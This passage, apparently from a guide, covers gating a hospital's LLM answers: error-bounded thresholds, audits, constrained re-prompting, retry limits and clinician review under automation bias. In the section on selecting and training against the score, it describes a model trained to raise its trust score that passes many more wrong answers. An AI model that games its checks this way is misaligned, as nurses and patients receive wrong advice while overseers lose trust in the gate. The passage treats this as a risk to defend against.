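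The study also recalculates its costs for cheaper and more expensive reviews, but those results are inconclusive. As the price of a review rises, the cost for GPT-4o mini falls from 78 to 38, then rises to 178. With the gate's decisions fixed, the cost should not fall, because a higher review price can only increase it. This problem doesn't affect the AUC results, which don't use the cost formula.

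### Choosing a threshold with an error bound

A threshold may have worked on past answers partly by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a reliable ranking doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. To guarantee a limit, the hospital has to allow for the size of its sample.

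Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that works with any score:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate and a confidence level, such as 5% and 95%.
2. List a few candidate thresholds before looking at any grades.
3. Grade a set of answers, called the calibration set. For each threshold, count the answers it would release and the errors among them.
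4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
5. Use the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping its bound within the limit. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The Clopper–Pearson bound suits step 4. For k errors among n released answers, it is the rate U at which a result this good or better would be unlikely:

**P(k or fewer errors among n answers, if the true rate is U) = δ ÷ K**

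δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong, here 5%, and K is the number of candidate thresholds. Dividing δ by K compensates for testing several thresholds, any of which could look good by luck.

Suppose the hospital grades 1,000 answers and considers three thresholds. The scores and counts are invented.

| Threshold | Answers released | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
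| 0.80 | 810 | 45 | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 720 | 28 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 630 | 18 | 2.9% | 4.6% |

The 0.90 threshold has an observed error rate below 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%. The hospital therefore has to use 0.95, which lowers coverage from 72% to 63%. If it graded 4,000 answers and saw the same error rates, the upper bound on the error rate at 0.90 would fall to 4.7%, and the hospital could use that threshold. Grading the extra 3,000 answers would cost $12,000 at $4 each and let the hospital release about 90 more answers a day.

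Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random divisions of the data. With a 5% error limit on common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-14B had a usable threshold in every division. On average, 66.1% of its answers were released, and 4.4% of those were wrong. Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong, didn't have a usable threshold in any division. An "unattainable" result is useful because the hospital then knows to improve the model or the score before releasing any answers.

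The experiments did not divide the allowance among the thresholds, a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. For Vicuna-13B, only 14 of the 100 divisions produced a threshold, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the limit.

Another way to avoid dividing the allowance is to choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and calculate its bound on a second set. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers both this option and the fixed list of thresholds. Its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, so changing any part of the system means recalculating the bound.

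### When the questions or the model change

These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set, as if the hospital had drawn both at random from the same pool. A new protocol, a winter outbreak or a new group of users can break this assumption. The gate can also break it if nurses learn which wordings get a quick answer and change how they ask. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), a threshold chosen on one dataset may fail with another model, task or data split.

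The way a score combines its checks may carry over to new data better than its threshold does. Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, for example training on one set of maths problems and testing on a second. The combinations still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings. The study tested only how well the combinations ranked answers, so a hospital that moved its score to a new department would need to reset the threshold.

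A model update can also make the score less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that training a model to answer more accurately often weakened its own confidence signals. A separate confidence classifier, retrained on the updated model, ranked answers almost as well as before. The hospital should therefore refit its score and recalculate its threshold after each update.

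The same study supports keeping the threshold outside the model. One alternative is to train the model to decline uncertain questions, but in one such system, TruthRL, coverage barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Training the model for accuracy and adding an external gate gave a mean error rate 1.5 percentage points lower at the same coverage. The hospital can also tighten an external threshold within minutes, for example while it investigates a faulty protocol.

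Even while conditions stay the same, the guarantee applies only to released answers as a whole. Suppose 60 of the 630 released answers concern doses, and nine of those 60 are wrong. The error rate for doses is then 15%, although the overall rate is only 2.9%. The hospital needs a separate bound for any type of question where errors are especially harmful.

### Auditing released answers

Reviewers normally see only the answers the gate holds back, so they learn little about the errors it releases. The hospital can measure those errors by having pharmacists check a random sample of released answers. Alves and Vermeersch recommend reviewing some high-confidence answers to detect changes and provide new training data.

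Suppose pharmacists check 300 released answers over a month, about ten a day, and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

**e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%**

If the hospital checks 300 answers and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

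The sample has to be random. If pharmacists choose answers that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate, and if they wait for complaints, they will miss errors that nobody noticed. The calculation also assumes they recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70%, an audit that finds no errors supports an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate.

At the assumed error rate of 2.9%, the hospital should expect eight or nine errors in 300 released answers, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 6,000. An audit that finds no errors would therefore be a reason to check whether the auditors are missing them, as well as a reason to trust the gate. The hospital could give the auditors some answers with known errors and count how many they find.

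An overall audit that finds no errors is also weak evidence about rare but dangerous questions. If 30 of the 300 answers concern doses, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for doses is below about 9.5%. To bring that bound below 1%, the pharmacists would need to check about 300 dose answers and find no errors.

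## Constrained re-prompting of low-scoring answers

A constrained re-prompt is a second request that narrows what the model may do, such as answering only from named passages. It uses a model call instead of four minutes of a pharmacist's time, so it is worth trying before sending a low-scoring answer to a person. But it can help only if it removes whatever caused the low score. A request that rules out unsupported figures can fix an answer that states a maximum dose missing from the assistant's passages. Rewording the request won't produce the current isolation rule, though, if the hospital's only isolation protocol is out of date.

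### Matching the constraint to the cause

| What went wrong | How the hospital can tell | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A claim has no support | The grounding check returns "not addressed" or "contradicted" | Have the model answer only from named passages, quoting the supporting sentence before each claim |
| The question has two meanings | Fresh attempts answer different questions | Ask the user which one they meant |
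| The passages lack a needed fact | The list of needed facts has a gap | Search again with different terms, then ask again |
| The arithmetic is wrong | A program gets a different result | Have the model write out the sum and a calculator solve it |
| The output has the wrong form | Software can't read it | Have the model fill in a fixed schema, which is a set of named fields with permitted types of value |

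The quotation should come before the claim so that the copied sentence can shape what the model writes next.

An ambiguous question has to go back to the nurse, because re-prompting the model won't reveal what she meant. If an answer has several problems, the hospital should fix problems with the question first and the evidence second, because either can change the rest of the answer. If the checks don't identify a cause, or if two current protocols conflict, a person should review the case.

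Every re-prompt should also allow the reply "cannot be determined". Otherwise, a model restricted to four passages has to invent an answer when none of them contains the fact. The hospital should test this option on graded questions, because models may still guess when the fact is missing or abstain when it is there.

These pairings are a design proposal based on what each check detects. The experiments below mostly test revision in general, so they don't show how well each constraint works.

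### A request and its constrained version

Suppose the assistant received this request about the painkiller:

> Using the hospital's protocols, explain how to give this painkiller to an adult after surgery.

Its answer included a maximum of 4,000 mg, which the protocol doesn't state. The constrained version could be:

> Use only the protocol sections below. For each item, copy the sentence that states the rule, give its section number, and then state the rule in your own words.
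>
> 1. Time of the first dose
> 2. Interval between doses
> 3. Maximum dose in 24 hours
>
> If no section states an item, write "cannot be determined" for that item. Do not estimate it or use outside knowledge.

The sections follow in full. A good reply quotes Section 3 for the six-hour interval and has "cannot be determined" for the maximum. A program then checks that each quotation is in the protocol. The nurse still needs the maximum, so the hospital searches its other medicines policies and, if they don't include it either, asks a pharmacist.

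The new request leaves out the 4,000 mg figure. Asking "Is 4,000 mg right?" could lead the model to justify the number, or to drop it only because the question implied doubt.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Asking the model to find and fix its own mistakes would be simpler, but early results were discouraging. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that Huang and colleagues (2023) found models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argued that many reported gains came from impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. *AhaPro* (2026) cites two results that are more hopeful. Tyen and colleagues found that models corrected more errors when told where the errors were, and Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

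Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles in which a proposed solution is easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. It helped much less on expert-level questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. Gemini corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 9.3%.

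Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions and for 10 of 28 on grade-school maths. The effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

**change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate**

Here a is the accuracy before revision, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On the reading questions, revision corrected 35.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy still fell because the model began with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so revision corrected 122 answers but made 159 wrong.

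This is a good reason to re-prompt only low-scoring answers. Suppose the hospital's assistant, when re-prompted, corrects 40% of its wrong answers but changes 20% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Answers revised | Right before | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 60 | 170 | −110 |
| The 190 that failed the blind re-solve | 85 | 105 | 42 | 17 | +25 |

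But a low score doesn't guarantee that the model can fix the answer. Zhang tested gates designed to predict which revisions would help. One raised Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 86.0% on the reading questions, while revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. Another, on questions about cause and effect, left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

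Some apparent self-correction is only better formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in whether software can read it. In the small and mid-sized models it covers, nearly all the change in measured accuracy came from formatting. The hospital should therefore count format repairs separately from content corrections, or it may mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

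### Starting afresh or revising the old answer

Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single attempt, so part of the gain may have come from having another try. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of revision from the effect of another try on 378 short programming tasks. When a small model's program failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks it eventually solved.

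| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Starting over worked best for the two smaller models and was statistically tied for best for the largest. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over. Adding the test results didn't measurably help beyond the bare notice of failure, so even outside feedback may do little for a model that can't act on it.

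*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found that five larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, did no better on multiple-choice maths by revising their answers than by answering again. When told that an answer was wrong, the models corrected between 17% and 41% of their errors. Each question had four options, so guessing among the other three would have corrected 33%. A message such as "The check rejected your answer" may therefore achieve little unless it comes with new information, such as a passage or a calculation.

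*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for showing a model its old answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B its full previous solution to competition maths problems, called it "a previous attempt", and asked the model to solve the problem independently. After ten rounds, accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 63.6%, about two points higher than voting among fresh attempts with similar compute. Telling the model to check and correct the old solution raised accuracy to only 60.4%, and showing it only the old final answer raised accuracy to 59.3%.

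A re-prompt can reuse steps from a long maths solution but almost nothing from a short answer such as "48 hours". Wu and colleagues' best method corrected 3.84% of wrong answers per round and made 1.96% of right ones wrong. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 65%, which would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 54% but lower that of one that starts at 85%. The hospital should start afresh for short factual answers. For long calculations, it can compare revising the answer with starting afresh on graded questions.

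### Asking again for one field

When the assistant fills in a schema, most of the fields may be right, so the hospital can ask again for only the doubtful ones. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested models on extracting personal details from documents. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of its outputs had every field right.

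The CONSTRUCT method makes five calls to a checking model. Some score the whole output, some score each field, and some list the doubtful fields before giving an overall score. It then averages these results into one score for each field and one for the whole output. In an invoice example, the vendor scored 0.99 and the currency 0.98, but the date scored 0.03 and the amount 0.16. The explanation given for the date's score was that "2024-02-31" doesn't exist and the invoice shows February 12.

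One part of the overall score is the harmonic mean of the field scores, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For these four fields, the harmonic mean is about 0.10, while the ordinary average is 0.54.

For the painkiller, the hospital could keep the first dose and the interval and ask again only for the maximum. It would then need to check the fields together, because a wrong dose can conflict with a correct interval and maximum.

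CONSTRUCT found errors better than the other methods in every comparison of whole outputs, across five models and four datasets. However, Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells trust scoring. They tested how well the scores find errors for human review, not whether asking again would fix the fields with errors.

### Handing the question to a larger model

The hospital can also re-prompt with a different model. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model chose each of an agent's actions, and a larger model took over when the cheap one was uncertain. The larger model reasoned from scratch, and the agent accepted its choice without a further check.

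With Qwen3-80B as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one, the agent completed 80.8% of simulated household tasks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. It called GPT-5.2 for about 15% of steps, and the test cost about $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. In a grid-world game, handing uncertain steps to the larger model raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

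Much of the gain came from using the larger model at all. When the agent handed over steps at random, it still completed 77.0% of the household tasks and 93.0% of the games. The uncertainty score was a fairly weak predictor of which steps were wrong, with an AUC of about 0.7. At the hospital, the larger model's answer should go through the same checks as the original, because a larger model can also repeat a learned error every time.

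### A vendor's test on customer-service agents

Cleanlab has tested both re-prompting and escalation to people. Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, report that the company's trust scores cut agent failures by up to 50% on Tau²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. That figure covers both methods. Cleanlab was testing its own product, though it released the code.

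In the escalation test, a person took over as soon as one of the agent's messages scored below a threshold. Huang and Mueller then measured the failure rate among the remaining cases. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 cases, and the system escalates 30 cases, including 13 of those failures. The failure rate falls by half, from 20% to 10% (7 of 70), but people now have 30 cases to handle, and the agent hasn't improved. The post also says that lower thresholds reduced failures more, which is probably a slip, since a lower threshold escalates fewer cases.

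In the regeneration test, the agent rewrote low-scoring messages before anyone saw them. The new prompt included the old message, a warning that it was untrustworthy and the reason why. The system kept the new message only if it scored higher. Huang and Mueller report that this raised the success rate in all three areas. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because the success rate covers every case and is based on the benchmark rather than the trust score.

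The test compares the new agent with the original one, so it doesn't show how much a plain second attempt would have achieved. This matters because, with Verma's smallest model, repair with test results scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than starting afresh.

### Retrying until something passes

Any check that passes some wrong answers will pass more of them if the hospital keeps re-prompting. Suppose the hospital re-prompts 100 hard questions and releases the first answer to each that passes the check. Each attempt is right 40% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

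| Attempts allowed | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | 53 | 26 | 67% |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| No limit | 67 | 33 | 67% |

Going from one attempt to three raises the number of answers released from 54 to 90, but a third are still wrong, so nurses receive 30 wrong answers instead of 18. The increase in released answers could look like progress on a dashboard.

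The table assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the questions are easy, with an 80% chance of a correct answer on each attempt, and that the model always gets the other half wrong. The average chance of a correct answer is still 40%, but the easy questions pass early and the impossible ones remain.

| Attempt | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share right, before rounding |
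|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 19% |

After three attempts, the hospital would have released 37 wrong answers, and only 55% of all released answers would be right. A pass on the third attempt is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right than a pass on the first.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs checked by imperfect tests. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often very low. When a wrong program that passed did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was at most five for all four models. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit, the best number was zero. A check's error rate also depends on which model it is checking. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's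 accuracy is related to how often its wrong programs pass. If the hospital sends retries to another model, it should measure its check's error rate again.

### A retry limit and a separate final check

Under the review-cost rule from the previous section, the hospital should release an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 5.7%, which means odds of at least 16.5 to 1 that it is right. This limit uses the costs assumed there and reviewers who catch 70% of errors.

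The hard questions start at odds of 2 to 3, and passing the retry check triples them to 2 to 1. A final check has to supply the rest:

**multiplier needed from the final check = odds needed for release ÷ odds after the retry check**

Here that is 16.5 ÷ 2, or 8.25. A final check that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would be enough, because it multiplies the odds by 9 and brings the error rate down to 5.3%. This assumes the final check catches the retry check's mistakes as often as any others.

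The hospital can then apply the threshold to each attempt separately. When half of the questions are impossible, the answers that pass both checks are wrong 5.3% of the time on the first attempt and 13.5% on the second. The hospital therefore allows one re-prompt and sends the remaining questions to a person. If every question had the same 40% chance of a correct answer, the error rate would be 5.3% on every attempt, and only cost and delay would limit the retries. The hospital can't distinguish these cases by average accuracy, so it has to grade answers from each attempt.

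Until it has those grades, one re-prompt is a sensible limit. In Verma's tests, about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two. Tao and colleagues found almost no gain after the first revision.

The final check should use different evidence from the retry check. If retries stop when fresh attempts agree, for example, the final check could compare the answer with the current protocol. The final check should run once per question, and failed answers should go to a person. If the hospital sends them back for another try, the final check becomes part of the retry loop and has the same weakness as the retry check.

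### Selecting and training against the score

The same problem arises when the hospital generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model always gets a question wrong and the check has an independent 30% chance of passing each wrong answer, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Tuning can cause the same problem more slowly, since an engineer who tries 20 instructions and keeps the one with the highest average trust score may have picked the one that produces the errors the check is most likely to miss.

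Training a model to raise its score is riskier because it changes every later answer. Suppose the hospital does this, and the check still passes 90% of right answers but now passes 60% of wrong ones instead of 30%. If the assistant still gets 850 of 1,000 answers right, the gate releases 855 answers instead of 810. Coverage rises by 4.5 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers released doubles from 45 to 90, and the error rate among released answers rises from 5.6% to 10.5%.

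Wu and colleagues looked at six competition problems on which Qwen3-4B's most common answer was wrong. Before training, 5.7% of the model's answers to these problems were right. Their own method, which trained the model on its revisions, raised that to 12.8%. They compared it with five other training methods, which mostly rewarded or copied agreed answers. Four of these lowered the share of right answers to between 2.1% and 5.5%, while the fifth raised it to 8.3%. Six problems are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits the concern that rewarding agreement can strengthen a shared mistake.

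The hospital should keep its final check and a set of graded questions out of all tuning and training. After each change, it should run the new model on those questions, have people grade the answers, and measure again how many right and wrong answers pass the check. If the average trust score has risen but accuracy hasn't, the model has become better at passing the check, and the hospital should restore the earlier version or refit the score before releasing more answers.

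## Human review of low-scoring answers

Human review is the most expensive option for handling a low-scoring answer. It is worth the expense only if the reviewer can settle the case and notices the error.

### Cases that go straight to a person

Some low-scoring answers should skip the re-prompt, because a second model answer couldn't settle the question or would need a person's approval anyway.

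| Case | Example at the hospital | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| An error could cause serious harm | The maximum dose of a painkiller | A pharmacist who can open the patient's record |
| Two current sources conflict | One isolation protocol gives 48 hours and another gives 72 | The protocols' owners, who can withdraw one of them |
| The policy is unclear | A protocol says "soon after admission" but gives no time | The policy's owner, who can rewrite it |
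| A re-prompt has already failed | The new answer also scores below the threshold | Someone who works with the topic every week |

Each reviewer needs expertise, authority and access. A ward pharmacist may see that two protocols conflict but have no power to withdraw either. If a claim depends on the restricted opioid protocol, the reviewer must have permission to read it. The hospital should also limit who can see the review queue, since a case headed "covert audit limit" reveals that the rule exists to anyone who reads the list.

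### How often reviewers miss errors

Training in AI doesn't stop doctors from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

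Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

Doctors also miss errors when they edit AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. All but one sent at least one message with an error, according to Medical Economics.

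Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones.

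Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers both before and after they saw the AI's. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The published counts give this breakdown:

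| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians' overall accuracy rose by 12 points, but it fell by 18 points on the questions the AI got wrong. Among physicians who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 23 of 25 kept their answer when no cited passage seemed to support the AI, but only 8 of 23 did when at least one passage seemed to. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations, so the size of the citations' effect is uncertain.

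In both the message study and the dermatology study, people reached the right result in only about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. The hospital's assumption that reviewers catch 70% of errors therefore looks generous. The 190 answers that failed the blind re-solve included 105 errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of these would miss about 32, while reviewers who catch a third would miss 70.

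The hospital's reviewers do have the advantages of knowing the answer is suspect and being able to read the current protocol. None of these studies tested people on answers that a score had already flagged, so the hospital has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. It can plant known errors in the queue, as it does for its auditors. If reviewers caught 35 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%.

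### Where AI and people did better together

The dermatology study also supports combining people with AI. Of the 46 physicians, 37 became more accurate and only one became less accurate. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' work with and without AI. In the study, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. They did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But the physicians often left out useful suggestions from the AI, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.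 Adding the missing suggestions would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the AI achieved.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two earlier trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved decisions about patient care but made them slower.

These studies tested doctors who used AI to help answer a question, which isn't quite the same as reviewing an answer that a gate has held back. The AI in the dermatology study was wrong on 12.5% of decisions, whereas 55% of the 190 answers in the hospital's queue are wrong.

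### Whether to show the AI's answer first

That difference affects what reviewers should see. Suppose the hospital's reviewers were right as often as the physicians in the dermatology study, both before and after seeing the AI's answer.

| Group | AI answers that are wrong | Cases right before reviewers see the AI's answer | Cases right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 that changed when challenged | 15% | 126 | 146 |
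| 190 that failed the re-solve | 55% | 117 | 112 |

Seeing the AI's answer helps reviewers with the 180, where most answers are right, and slightly hurts with the 190. At these rates, seeing the answer stops helping once about 47% of the answers are wrong. Reviewers who have the protocol should do better in every column, and a difference of five cases is well within the uncertainty. Still, the case for showing reviewers the AI's answers first weakens as the gate gets better at collecting wrong ones.

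Trials haven't settled whether reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Forming a view first gives only partial protection against AI errors. The physicians in the dermatology study committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet when the AI was wrong, they abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

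There is better evidence for warning reviewers that a particular answer is doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which one helped.

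From those ratings, physicians could tell which of the six recommendations to doubt. Every answer in the hospital's queue has a low score, so the score adds little and the reason for it is more useful. For a short factual question, the reviewer should first read the question and the protocol and write an answer. The screen then shows the AI's answer and the reason for escalation. If the two answers differ, the reviewer quotes the sentence that shows which is right before closing the case.

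This order is too slow for a long summary, so the hospital can instead turn each doubtful claim into a neutral question and show the rest unchanged.

### The review packet

The packet for the painkiller answer could look like this:

- **Question:** How should I give this painkiller to an adult after surgery?
- **Point to settle:** What is the maximum dose in 24 hours?
- **Relevant passage:** Section 3 in full, with its version date and a link to the whole protocol.
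- **Disputed claim, hidden until the reviewer answers:** "Do not exceed 4,000 mg in 24 hours."
- **Reason for escalation, also hidden until then:** No section states a maximum, and a re-prompt limited to the protocol returned "cannot be determined".

Section 3 covers the right drug, so a busy reviewer might assume it supports the 4,000 mg. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves an answer or merely matches its subject. After the reviewer has answered, the hospital's screen could add a line such as "Sentence stating a maximum: none found". Any software that highlights parts of the passage should do so without access to the AI's answer, as theirs did, because otherwise it may pick out only the sentences that seem to agree with it.

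If two protocols conflict, the packet needs both passages side by side, with the date and owner of each.

The model's explanation can stay out of the packet unless the reviewer asks for it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't fully restore their accuracy.

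A packet built around one disputed claim can also hide what the answer leaves out. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' potentially severe errors. The packet should therefore include the grounding check's list of facts that a full answer needs and mark any that are missing from the answer.

### Staffing the queue

The earlier estimates allowed four minutes per review. Answers in this queue are more likely to need rewriting, so this estimate assumes six. Reviewing the 190 answers that failed the re-solve would then take 19 hours a day. Adding the 180 that changed when challenged would bring the total to 370 answers and 37 hours a day.

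If reviewers catch 70% of errors, they will find about 74 in the first 19 hours, or nearly four an hour, and about 19 in the next 18 hours, or about one an hour. A hospital that is short of staff should start with the 190 answers, along with any dose questions among the 180.

Six minutes may be too optimistic, because correcting a draft isn't always quicker than writing an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts and that time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context in a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations.

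Some reviews may also be unnecessary. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York health system generated drafts for every message, although 80% of the messages never got a reply. The hospital can avoid similar waste by letting a nurse cancel a question once she finds the answer elsewhere.

Reviewers also need spare time, because questions arrive unevenly. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

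**average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)**

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. With six-minute reviews, the wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 114 minutes at 95%. Handling 19 hours of reviews a day at 80% means paying for about 24 hours of reviewer time, or three eight-hour shifts.

Now suppose that staff can review only 95 of the 190 answers, chosen at random. About 52 of those 95 are wrong, and reviewers miss about 16 of those errors. The hospital can queue the other 95, withhold them or release them unreviewed.

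| What happens to the other 95 | Wrong answers from the 190 that reach staff that day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital queues them | 16 | The backlog grows by 95 cases a day |
| The hospital withholds them | 16 | 95 people get no answer, though the AI was right for about 42 of them |
| The hospital releases them | 68 | The error rate among answers released without review rises from 5.6% to 10.8% |

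A queue only works when the shortage of reviewers is temporary. After five days the backlog is 475 cases, and a new question waits five days for review, by which time the nurse has asked a colleague or guessed.

Withholding low-scoring answers is safer if the message tells the person asking where else to get an answer, for example by giving a link to the protocol and the duty pharmacist's number. But it moves work from the reviewers to the wards, and some staff may turn to another chatbot that doesn't check the reliability of its answers. Releasing the answers raises coverage from 81% to 90.5% but undoes half of the improvement from the re-solve.

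Of the 95, the hospital can review the dose questions first, withhold any others that could cause harm, and release low-risk answers such as phone extensions with a warning that nobody has checked them. If the shortage lasts, it needs to add reviewers or rewrite unclear protocols so that fewer cases need review.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

A score threshold considers only how likely the AI is to be wrong. Learning to defer also considers how likely each reviewer is to be wrong. As Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out the standard version, the system sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected cost:

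**expected cost = chance of being wrong × cost of an error + fee**

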